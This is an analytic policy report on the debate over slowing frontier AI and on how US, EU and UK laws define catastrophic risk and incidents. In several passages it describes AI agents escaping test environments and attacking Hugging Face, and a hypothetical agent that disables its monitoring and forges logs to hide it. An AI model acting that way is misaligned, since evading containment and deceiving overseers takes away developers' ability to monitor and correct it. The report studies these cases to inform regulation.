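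In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add that demanding more evidence can be a way to delay regulation, as it was for tobacco and fossil fuel companies. AI companies also hold much of the relevant evidence, so proof may be lacking partly because no rules require them to share it. The researchers want governments to start with rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and collecting incident reports.

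An official who thinks the danger is unproven therefore has equally good reasons to oppose a general slowdown for now and to support mandatory reporting. California governor Gavin Newsom also asked for empirical evidence when he vetoed a safety bill in 2024. The administration's October demand for incident reports fits this position much better than it fits the president's claim of a hoax.

### Slowing down would hand the lead to China

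On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was concerned instead that the US would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win, and he put its lead over China at about a year. Three days later he said that "whoever wins AI wins".

If the lead is a year, a single 90-day delay would use up about a quarter of it. If every American company had to wait 30 days before each training run, as in the earlier example, while Chinese companies continued at full speed, a one-year lead would disappear after five years, or after 28 months with a 90-day wait. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, as the AI Futures Project believes.

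Trump has a point about a long slowdown by the US alone. But the employees' letter asked for an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, and Amodei wanted global coordination only as far as governments could verify compliance. If the US and China slowed equally, the American lead would stay the same. Equal slowing would have to be verified, though, and rival states have never tested a system for checking each other's AI development. Without one, an agreement might bind only the side that kept its word. That is a reason to build such a system, as the letter requested. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, noted that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Chinese leader Xi Jinping's position.

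The China argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* replied that as long as alignment and control are unsolved, winning the race "just means being the first to risk disaster". Speed helps if the main danger is that China gets a powerful weapon first, but not if it is loss of control, because an American system that escaped would threaten Americans too. In that case, it might be best to use some of a one-year lead to work on safety.

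The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is also a forecast about something that has never happened. It may be correct, but an official who rejects predictions of extinction for lack of evidence should hold this one to the same standard.

### The warnings serve the companies that give them

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. Such rules usually help large companies through the cost of compliance. If a yearly audit costs $10 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1 per cent of it, while a rival with $50 million spends 20 per cent. The large company may welcome the audit because its rival cannot afford one.

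Sacks made the broadest accusation, describing the alarm about AI as a political ploy and suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Ferguson, the FTC chairman, also suspected on 15 September that the companies wanted rules to keep out challengers. Vance called their requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He had held this view since his speech in Paris, where he said that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents" (quoted by Reuters). According to a lightly edited transcript, he also urged leaders there to ask whether the safety rules that a large company requests would benefit the public or the company (lmmx, 2025, *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*).

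Trump was suspicious because he thought the rules would ruin the companies. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Ferguson distrusted the companies because he thought the rules would help them, and the same rules can't both help and ruin the same company.

A speaker's motive does not determine whether a claim is true. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire, but the danger of fire is real. The people who dismiss the risk have interests too. Huang's company sells chips that a slowdown would leave unsold, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Some of the people giving the warnings do not run AI companies, including Coxon, who left his job, and Nate Soares of MIRI. We should judge the evidence directly, because disqualifying everyone with a commercial interest would exclude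 most of the best-informed people on both sides.

Motive does matter when a government decides who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", The Indian Express reported. A government could address this by having a public body set the standards in the open, or by exempting small developers, as the state laws and the FRONTIER Act do with thresholds for revenue and spending.

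But exemptions for small companies can conflict with safety. In August, Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). A month later, Sacks described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly. If Ferguson is right about costs, small companies will be able to build dangerous models sooner, and a threshold that protects them from red tape will also exempt them from safety duties. Lawmakers would then need to base the threshold on what a model can do and help small companies pay for the tests.

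### Existing law is enough

On 13 September, Sacks reminded the companies that they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack. This was also an argument against new rules. He has insisted that existing liability laws are enough to make companies minimise harm, according to The Straits Times. Trump and Ferguson have stressed that they will strictly enforce existing laws against bad conduct, according to Baker Botts.

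Liability works well for ordinary harm. If a faulty model costs a hospital $10 million, the developer can pay and has a financial incentive to prevent the next fault. That incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds the developer's assets.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $300 billion in damage, which is within the range that Amodei feared from a swarm of agents. The developer could halve that chance by holding the model back for two weeks to repair a flaw, at a cost of $100 million. The delay would reduce the expected damage by 0.0005 × $300 billion, or $150 million, for a net benefit to society of $50 million. But a developer with $50 billion in assets cannot pay more than that in damages, so the delay would reduce its expected payments by only 0.0005 × $50 billion, or $25 million. If it cared only about money, it would release the model at once.

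Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, since an insurer with billions at stake would want to inspect the model, but legislators would have to require it. Payment can't compensate people who have died, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working court to order it.

The administration has also tried to narrow the liability this argument depends on, since its March framework would shield developers from state penalties for other people's crimes. A cyberattack by a criminal using a model is one of the clearest cases of the exposure Sacks described. The Super Intelligence Force must determine whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable, so the government has not settled how much those laws cover.

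Sacks is right that companies have reasons to be careful even without new rules. OpenAI repeatedly stopped its own work in 2026, and it had customers, a reputation and assets to protect. But these incentives are weakest for the largest losses, which are the ones the warnings are about.

### AI is a normal technology

Officials often compare AI with earlier inventions. In Paris, Vance likened it to a new industrial revolution and said it would make workers more productive. On 1 December 2026 he told students in Alabama, "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine," as long as people remember they must control the robots, according to The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address*.

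*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the scholarly case for a similar view. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They think keeping control requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

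Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications advance on different timescales. A laboratory can produce a better model within months, but a hospital then needs a product based on that model, evidence that it works, trained staff and permission to use it. Electricity also spread slowly, because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their factories around them. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

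Second, they expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, with more and more human work consisting of supervising it. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. Organisations rarely give a new system important responsibilities until it has done well at smaller ones. If a system badly misunderstood its instructions, this would usually show up in a minor task long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid.

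The paper concludes from these arguments that governments should make reducing uncertainty a goal in its own right and prepare society to withstand many kinds of attack and accident, an approach it calls resilience. Better email filters, for example, protect people from fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. It argues that policies designed to contain a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating it in a few companies that everyone depended on.

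Narayanan restated the case in 2026, shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he told Mounk that threats to humanity's existence were among the "valid things to worry about" and that he was glad people were researching them. He doubted that these threats would arrive quickly, because many bottlenecks delay a more capable model's effects on the world. An official who uses the comparison with electricity to call the warnings a hoax goes further than Narayanan does.

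The events of July are mixed evidence for this position. Slow adoption reduces only the dangers that depend on customers using AI, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own test, before anyone had bought, approved or installed anything. AI research also has few of the usual bottlenecks, because a company that builds a model can immediately use it to help develop the next one. But the agents did little damage, and OpenAI repaired its systems and tightened its rules, as industries normally do after accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect more failures of this kind, each small enough to learn from. Amodei thinks the failures will grow faster than the repairs. A single attack cannot show who is right, but incident reports over several years might.

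The paper also calls its forecast the median outcome and acknowledges that it is uncertain. Most houses never burn down, but people still insure them. Even if AI will probably be normal, a government still has to decide how much to spend guarding against the chance that it won't be.

### How small a probability justifies a delay?

A delay is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by more than it costs, that is, if *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*. Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk that the delay removes, *L* the loss and *C* the cost of the delay.

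In the liability example, *r* was one half, *L* was $300 billion and *C* was $100 million, so the two-week delay pays off if *p* is above about 1 in 1,500. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that slowing the whole field for a year costs $1 trillion and halves the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. That slowdown pays off only if *p* is above 1 in 50.

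| Assumed probability of the catastrophe | Two-week delay of one model: expected loss avoided, at a cost of $0.1 billion | One-year slowdown of the field: expected loss avoided, at a cost of $1,000 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.15 billion | $50 billion |
| 1 in 50 | $3 billion | $1,000 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $15 billion | $5,000 billion |

A sceptic who accepts the probability in the first row and a worried researcher who accepts the one in the last can agree on the two-week delay, but not on the slowdown. At 1 in 10, the slowdown saves five times what it costs, while at 1 in 1,000 it wastes 95 per cent of the money. The formula can't settle their disagreement, because the result depends entirely on the probability each of them starts with.

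If the possible loss is human extinction, the calculation favors a slowdown even at probabilities too small to estimate. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each puts the loss at $80,000 trillion, so the one-year slowdown pays off at any probability above 1 in 40,000. No one can tell 1 in 40,000 from 1 in 4 million for an event without precedent. Someone could justify almost any sacrifice in this way by naming a large enough disaster.

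The other numbers are open to dispute too. A slowdown might let a less careful developer take the lead, which is the concern behind the argument about China. That would increase the risk, so *r* would be negative and no probability could justify slowing down. A slowdown may also lead to deaths. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* raised the question of how an eighteen-month pause would affect cancer cures, and if AI would bring those cures sooner, the cost estimate of $1 trillion a year could be far too low.

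Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure, but a government still has to judge how likely extinction is, because refusing to slow down is also a decision. Under the assumptions above, refusing is right only if the probability is below 1 in 50.

Better evidence would be valuable even to a government that could not choose between the estimates. Suppose it thinks 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely to be correct. If it has to decide now, the one-year slowdown has an expected net benefit of about $1.5 trillion. If it could first find out which estimate was correct, it would slow down only in the dangerous case and expect to gain $2 trillion, so the information would be worth about $475 billion. Tests, audits and incident reports will never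 provide certainty, but they cost so little by comparison that even a slight reduction in uncertainty would justify them.

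## How do laws separate near-term harm from catastrophe?

Legislators who want developers to guard against a catastrophe have to define it. The June 2026 discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The three state laws use the same numbers.

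The threshold is low compared with warnings of human extinction, which would kill about 160 million times as many people. A bad train crash can seriously injure 51 people, enough to meet the threshold. Because a numerical threshold alone would cover many ordinary accidents, the laws add conditions about what the model did, whether anyone could foresee the harm and who built the model.

### The definitions side by side

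The core definition is the same in California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA, 2025) and in the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly, apart from the way they write the numbers. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, changes a few phrases. The June draft had fewer conditions than any of these texts.

| Element | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | June draft |
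|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "foreseeable and material risk" | Same | Same |
| Developer's part | Its work will "materially contribute" to the harm | Same | No such test |
| Size | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Number of events | "a single incident" | Same | No limit |
| Help with weapons | "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Assistance "that is not publicly available" with those or a "cyber weapon" | Assistance "that is not publicly available", but no cyber weapons |
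| Autonomous action | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | The same acts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention" | Same as the FRONTIER Act |
| Escape | "evading the control" of the developer or user | Same | Same |
| Exclusions | Information already public in similar form; lawful federal activity; harm to which the model did not materially contribute | Same | Lawful federal activity only |

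**Size.** The requirement of "a single incident" matters as much as the numbers. If a gang used a model in 40 unconnected attacks that each did $30 million in damage, the total would be $1.2 billion, but each attack would reach only 3 per cent of the threshold. The June draft would have let the government add them together. The requirement also excludes harm that builds up gradually, such as lost jobs or the erosion of privacy that worries Vance. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage in New York or under the federal bill, although a serious breach at a large AI company could easily erase more than $1 billion of its market value.

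To count as catastrophic under these laws, a harm must be large enough and have a listed cause. Suppose a model misreads scans at a hundred hospitals and 200 patients die. The toll is four times the threshold, but medical error is not a listed cause, so the laws would leave the case to medical regulators and the courts. Summaries can obscure the need to meet both tests. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists mass casualties and weapons assistance as if either were enough.

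The federal wording on weapons is broader in one respect. It could cover a model that gave a beginner useful advice that isn't publicly available, even if that advice was only at the level of a good undergraduate and so might not count as "expert-level" help.

None of the texts defines "foreseeable" or "material". A developer that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deadly chemical attack can foresee the attack, even though it will probably never happen. The RAISE bill of 2025 covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and the *Guide to the RAISE Act* puts the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people. New York's 2026 rewrite therefore covers more risks, although it dropped the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

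Every version lists evading control as a cause, so an official who considers loss of control science fiction would have difficulty excluding it as unforeseeable. The official could still argue that a particular model is too weak to evade control.

All four definitions apply only to models above the compute threshold, so a smaller model would fall outside them even if it helped a terrorist make a nerve agent. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities.

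Many familiar harms fall outside all of these definitions. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) describes states considering frontier bills alongside separate bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. Congress followed a similar division in the June draft, which would have overridden state rules on building models but not those on companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*.

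### Three cases

The laws use the definition in two requirements. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks in advance, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" after they happen. An event can fall under one requirement and not the other.

| Case | Catastrophic risk under the state laws? | Reportable in the states? | Reportable under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
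| Criminals use a model to attack a hospital, and two patients die | No | No | No |
| An agent breaks into a company's systems and harms nobody | Only if it points to a foreseeable risk of a far worse break-in | Probably not | Probably, as a loss of control |
| A model disables its own monitoring during ordinary work | Only if this could lead to harm above the threshold | Only if it deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably, as a loss of control |

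In the hospital attack, the criminals use software the model helped them write to encrypt patient records, then demand a ransom. The damage is far too small to count as a catastrophe, and the model stays under its users' control. The police would investigate the attack as an ordinary crime.

Suppose instead that the same gang shuts down a hospital chain and 60 patients die. The attack is now large enough, but the state laws would probably still not treat it as a catastrophe, because their cyberattack clause applies only if no human meaningfully oversaw the model, and their list of weapons omits cyber weapons. The FRONTIER Act would cover the attack if the ransomware counted as a cyber weapon, a term the bill doesn't define, and if the model's help was not publicly available. All four laws would cover the attack if an AI agent chose the hospitals, broke in and demanded the ransom by itself.

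The state laws thus treat the same 60 deaths differently depending on how closely people directed the model. That makes sense if the laws are meant to deal with systems nobody controls, because prosecutors can pursue a gang. It makes less sense if they are meant to prevent mass deaths, since the developer could have limited the model's hacking ability in either case.

The attack on Hugging Face comes close to the second case. KQED reported that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, and at first nobody knew whether the intruder had taken customer data. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. But LawAI, a research organisation, found it "far from clear" whether any of the three state laws required a report.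 Snow's reading matters more in practice because his office receives the reports in California.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar breakouts at Anthropic and Meta did not trigger the law either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly asked for changes to SB 53 about a month after learning of the attack.

A harmless break-in still affects a developer's legal duties, because it makes a harmful one easier to foresee. After July, a large developer could hardly leave escapes from test environments out of its risk assessments. But the state learns much less from requiring a risk assessment than it would from a prompt report of what happened.

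The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, might also not cover the attack. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and systems offered to third parties. The attack began inside a test, and one of the models involved had not been released.

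The third case depends on how the model disabled its monitoring. Suppose an agent turns off a logging program because it slows down a task. This weakens the developer's oversight but may not deceive anyone, so the state laws would probably not require a report. If the agent also forged log entries to hide the gap, it would meet the test of deception. The developer would then have to decide whether the behaviour showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and a company facing bad publicity has a motive to decide that it did not.

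The June draft would have left less room for argument because it counted any failure of a model's "risk-mitigation measures" as an incident. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the draft does not require the failure to be serious. The draft would therefore have covered an agent that switched off its logs for any reason. It might also have covered every successful jailbreak, which could have sent officials thousands of trivial reports.

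### Catastrophe without extinction or speed

SB 53's findings call for "targeted interventions" and also list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible sources of catastrophe. So laws that their supporters describe as narrow already regulate the dangers that Trump calls a hoax. These laws are narrow because they cover few companies and mostly require plans and disclosures.

The federal executive branch has drawn up a similar list without a statute. The Super Intelligence Force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These topics closely match the causes in the state laws. The study does not commit the government to act, but officials who thought loss of control was pure fiction would have had little reason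 to commission it.

No definition treats extinction separately. It counts because it would kill more than 50 people, and a developer whose model might kill everyone has the same duties as one whose model might seriously injure 51. The FRONTIER Act could distinguish between the two cases indirectly, because its verifiers must weigh the size of a risk against the model's benefits. The state laws don't require that comparison.

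The definitions also leave out the speed of development. Each concerns the risk from a particular developer's models, so a company could comply fully while its models' capabilities doubled every four months. Amodei's main worry is that AI research will advance faster than safeguards across the field. Under any of these laws, that would count as a catastrophic risk only if it gave some model a foreseeable way to cause enough harm.

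Lieu's bill comes closer to regulating speed. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but of a system that had already caused an incident. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, defines the risks it covers by their cause and requires no minimum number of casualties. The National Security Agency would review models for serious cyber threats and for assistance with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. MeriTalk does not list loss of control among the review topics.

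### The dispute over "near-term" and "long-term"

Researchers were arguing about this division before any of these laws existed. Some studied "near-term" problems such as privacy and biased decisions, while others studied the "long-term" problems of systems far more capable than any then available. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the split a mistake and argued that each side was neglecting the connections between the two sets of problems. For instance, a government that learns to inspect today's systems will be better prepared to inspect stronger ones.

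Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate questions: how capable the AI systems are, when their effects will occur, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A researcher could worry about an extreme but uncertain harm from existing systems, and neither label would describe that worry well.

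The statutes fit these four questions better than they fit the two labels. The casualty threshold concerns how extreme a harm is, "foreseeable" concerns certainty, and the compute threshold is a rough substitute for capability. The core definitions don't mention timing, so a biological attack can be a catastrophic risk whether it happens next month or in five years. "Near-term harm" is therefore a misleading name for what these laws exclude. The ransomware attack falls outside them because it is small and because people directed it, regardless of when it happens.

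The labels still describe a real difference in priorities. Researchers who study biased hiring software and those who study AI takeovers compete for some of the same money and political attention, and better terms won't change that. But better terms can clarify where people disagree. Vance and Amodei would presumably both regard mass death as extreme, and they disagree mostly about how certain the harms are and how capable AI will become.

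### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate through what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. For example, one neighbour might want a lower speed limit to protect children and another to reduce noise, and they can vote for it together without settling which matters more.

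*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, named disclosure, transparency and outside audits as measures that both large developers and safety advocates support. He thought this part of the debate could move quickly. A company may want audits to reassure customers, while an advocate may want them because an auditor could catch a model deceiving its developer.

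Incident reports are an even better candidate because they can also help settle the underlying disagreement. LawAI argues that observing real incidents can help resolve political and empirical disputes, and that mandatory reporting narrows the gap between what companies and governments know.

Such agreements are harder to maintain when people have to write or interpret the rule in detail. Two legislators can agree that developers must report serious incidents, but they need to discuss their reasons before they can define a serious incident. A legislator who sees reporting as a response to injuries will want to hear about loss of control only if somebody is hurt. One who fears a takeover will want to hear about harmless escapes too, since a warning after the catastrophe is useless. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act differ on whether developers must report loss of control that hurts nobody.

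An agreement also covers only the policies that both sides have reason to support. A sceptic and a worried researcher can both support audits, but the researcher's case for limiting the pace of AI development rests on a forecast that the sceptic rejects. Stix and Maas's approach can therefore explain how guardrails attract a broad coalition, but it gives little reason to hope that the coalition will go on to support a slowdown.

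### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

People who work on AI's present harms often worry that talk of extinction will take attention away from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

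Hoes and Gilardi showed one group of participants news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, another group headlines about its immediate effects on society, and a third group headlines about its benefits. They then asked participants how concerned they were about various risks. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from problems such as bias, the participants who read those warnings should have worried less about such problems than the others did.

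Headlines warning of catastrophe raised participants' concern about it, but their concern about immediate harms stayed high. They were still much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones.

The experiments' finding of no distraction is good evidence against a large effect, but they could have missed a small one. If each experiment had a third of the participants, divided equally among the three kinds of headline, about 1,200 people would have read each kind. A comparison between two groups of that size would usually detect a difference as small as about 0.11 standard deviations, which is equivalent to moving an average person up or down by fewer than five places in a queue of 100.

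They are weaker evidence about politics. Reading a few headlines is different from following months of news coverage, and a person can worry about two problems at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills. A committee that spends all its available time on biological weapons can't also take up hiring software, even if its members care about both. California nevertheless passed a companion chatbot law in the same year as SB 53, which suggests that a legislature with enough time can handle both subjects.

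## Do the EU, the UK and China draw the same line?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of harm, with rules for hiring software and medical devices and separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for these models and can order a developer to take one off the European market. The UK has no law of this kind. China makes companies register chatbots before offering them to the public, mainly to control their content.

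### What the EU requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. That is a tenth of the threshold in the three US state laws, and the Act has no revenue test, so it reaches more models and smaller companies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer can try to show that a model above it poses no such risk.

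Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American laws. It includes harm to health, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely, and it requires no minimum number of deaths.

Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that they will. A company can learn this while planning a training run, so officials may hear of a model months before its release.

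The Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories send the Commission a safety framework and a report on each model, and they normally have to bring in outside evaluators.

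The chapter also requires each signatory to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds that the risk stays within that limit. On paper this goes further than anything in the state laws, because it covers development as well as release. But the company sets the limit and judges its own evidence, so a lenient company can easily meet the requirement.

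Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A serious breach must be reported even if nobody is injured, so the Code is more likely than the Illinois law to cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

### What the Commission can do to a model

For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require changes. If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce that risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

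The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Calumet, the hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue, that would be $60 million, or about 11 days of revenue, compared with 13 hours of revenue under the Illinois maximum.

The Commission had sent its first requests for information by mid-September, according to Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also had access to most frontier models and was testing them.

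The European Commission can keep a model out of a market of about 450 million people, but it can't prevent an American company from training the model or selling it elsewhere. The AI Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A company that used a model only internally, to automate AI research, might therefore escape much of the law, and this is the use that worries Amodei most.

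### The rules the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU postponed a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. Under the amending law, known as the Omnibus, those duties begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned.

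The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. But models will keep improving during the delay. If capability doubles every four months, as in the earlier illustration, they will be 16 times as capable on the new date as on the old one.

The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over systemic risk, so the EU began enforcing its rules on extreme dangers while its rules on AI in hiring and credit were on hold. People who fear that a focus on catastrophe takes attention from present harms could cite this sequence, although delays to the standards explain it at least as well.

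### What Brussels said about slowing down

The Commission answered Amodei three times in three days. On 14 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission favoured innovation that complies with the AI Act, according to Politis' *Καινοτομία στην AI μόνο με αυστηρή συμμόρφωση στην Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση*. He said it was up to the companies to decide whether to stop developing unsafe models, and that they had to prove their services were safe.

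On 15 September Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said a global agreement to slow AI development was unrealistic because someone would always want to go faster. Infobae's *Bruselas no ve realista un acuerdo global para ralentizar el desarrollo* (2026) reports that she wanted international safety standards instead. She considered cyberattacks the main danger, followed by biological threats. ABC Color's *Vicepresidenta de la CE no ve realista un acuerdo global* (2026) reports that she compared AI with nuclear energy and said terrorists must not get hold of advanced models.

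A day later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, endorsed pacing in her annual speech to the European Parliament. "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too," she said. Business Standard's *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) describes this as support for a pause, but it quotes the words "slow down" and "pace". She based her case on hacking and on models that help build their successors, and cited agents that had escaped their test environments.

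By comparison, the steps von der Leyen announced against the hacking threat were modest. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), the EU would work with Canada, the UK and others on evaluating models, verification and early warning, and she would invite the leading laboratories to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. Virkkunen had rejected a worldwide agreement, and von der Leyen did not propose one, so their positions are compatible. Together they amount to approval of a slowdown that the companies would have to organise themselves.

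European competition law makes it difficult for AI companies to agree to slow down. The EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements between companies that "limit or control" technical development, though it allows exceptions for agreements that benefit consumers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, wrote that Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, and that Europe had put much of this into law in August 2025. That is fair as a description of outside evaluation, but the AI Act contains no antitrust waiver, so two companies that agreed to hold back their next models would run the same kind of legal risk in the EU as in the US.

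By November, European leaders were talking more about speed. They held their first strategic discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November, with guests including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the head of the French developer Mistral. Von der Leyen said beforehand that they would discuss risks including AI escaping control, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen*. António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, wanted the EU to use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reports that he also called for much more money to close the gap with foreign competitors. The EU is raising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

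On 30 November von der Leyen said that Europe might be behind in frontier models and had to speed up. TRT Haber's *AB hızla sanayide yapay zekayı kullanmayı planlıyor* reports that she argued against relying on foreign AI because the US had restricted foreign access to its best models in June and China had proposed export controls on model weights in October. A report she received that day counted 59 notable American models, 35 Chinese ones and two from Europe (including the UK) in the previous year.

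Von der Leyen can ask American laboratories to slow down and European ones to speed up without contradicting herself, as long as the Europeans are only catching up with models that already exist. The two requests would conflict once a European company reached the frontier. They give American critics a reason to ask whether Europe supports pacing for safety or because it is behind.

### The UK tests models but cannot stop them

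The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, to see whether they can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, whether their safeguards are weak, and whether they show signs that they could evade control. Companies give it access voluntarily. If the institute finds a serious flaw, it can tell the developer, but it can't order a repair or delay the release. It has about as much formal power as CAISI, its American counterpart.

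Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that the UK would "test and understand AI before we regulate it". The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose recommendations don't bind ministers, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

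Even without a frontier law, British authorities have some power over AI products. The data protection regulator can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully. Its Italian equivalent did so in 2023, and ChatGPT was offline in Italy for about four weeks. Such an order does not address catastrophic risk, and a company can comply by changing its privacy practices.

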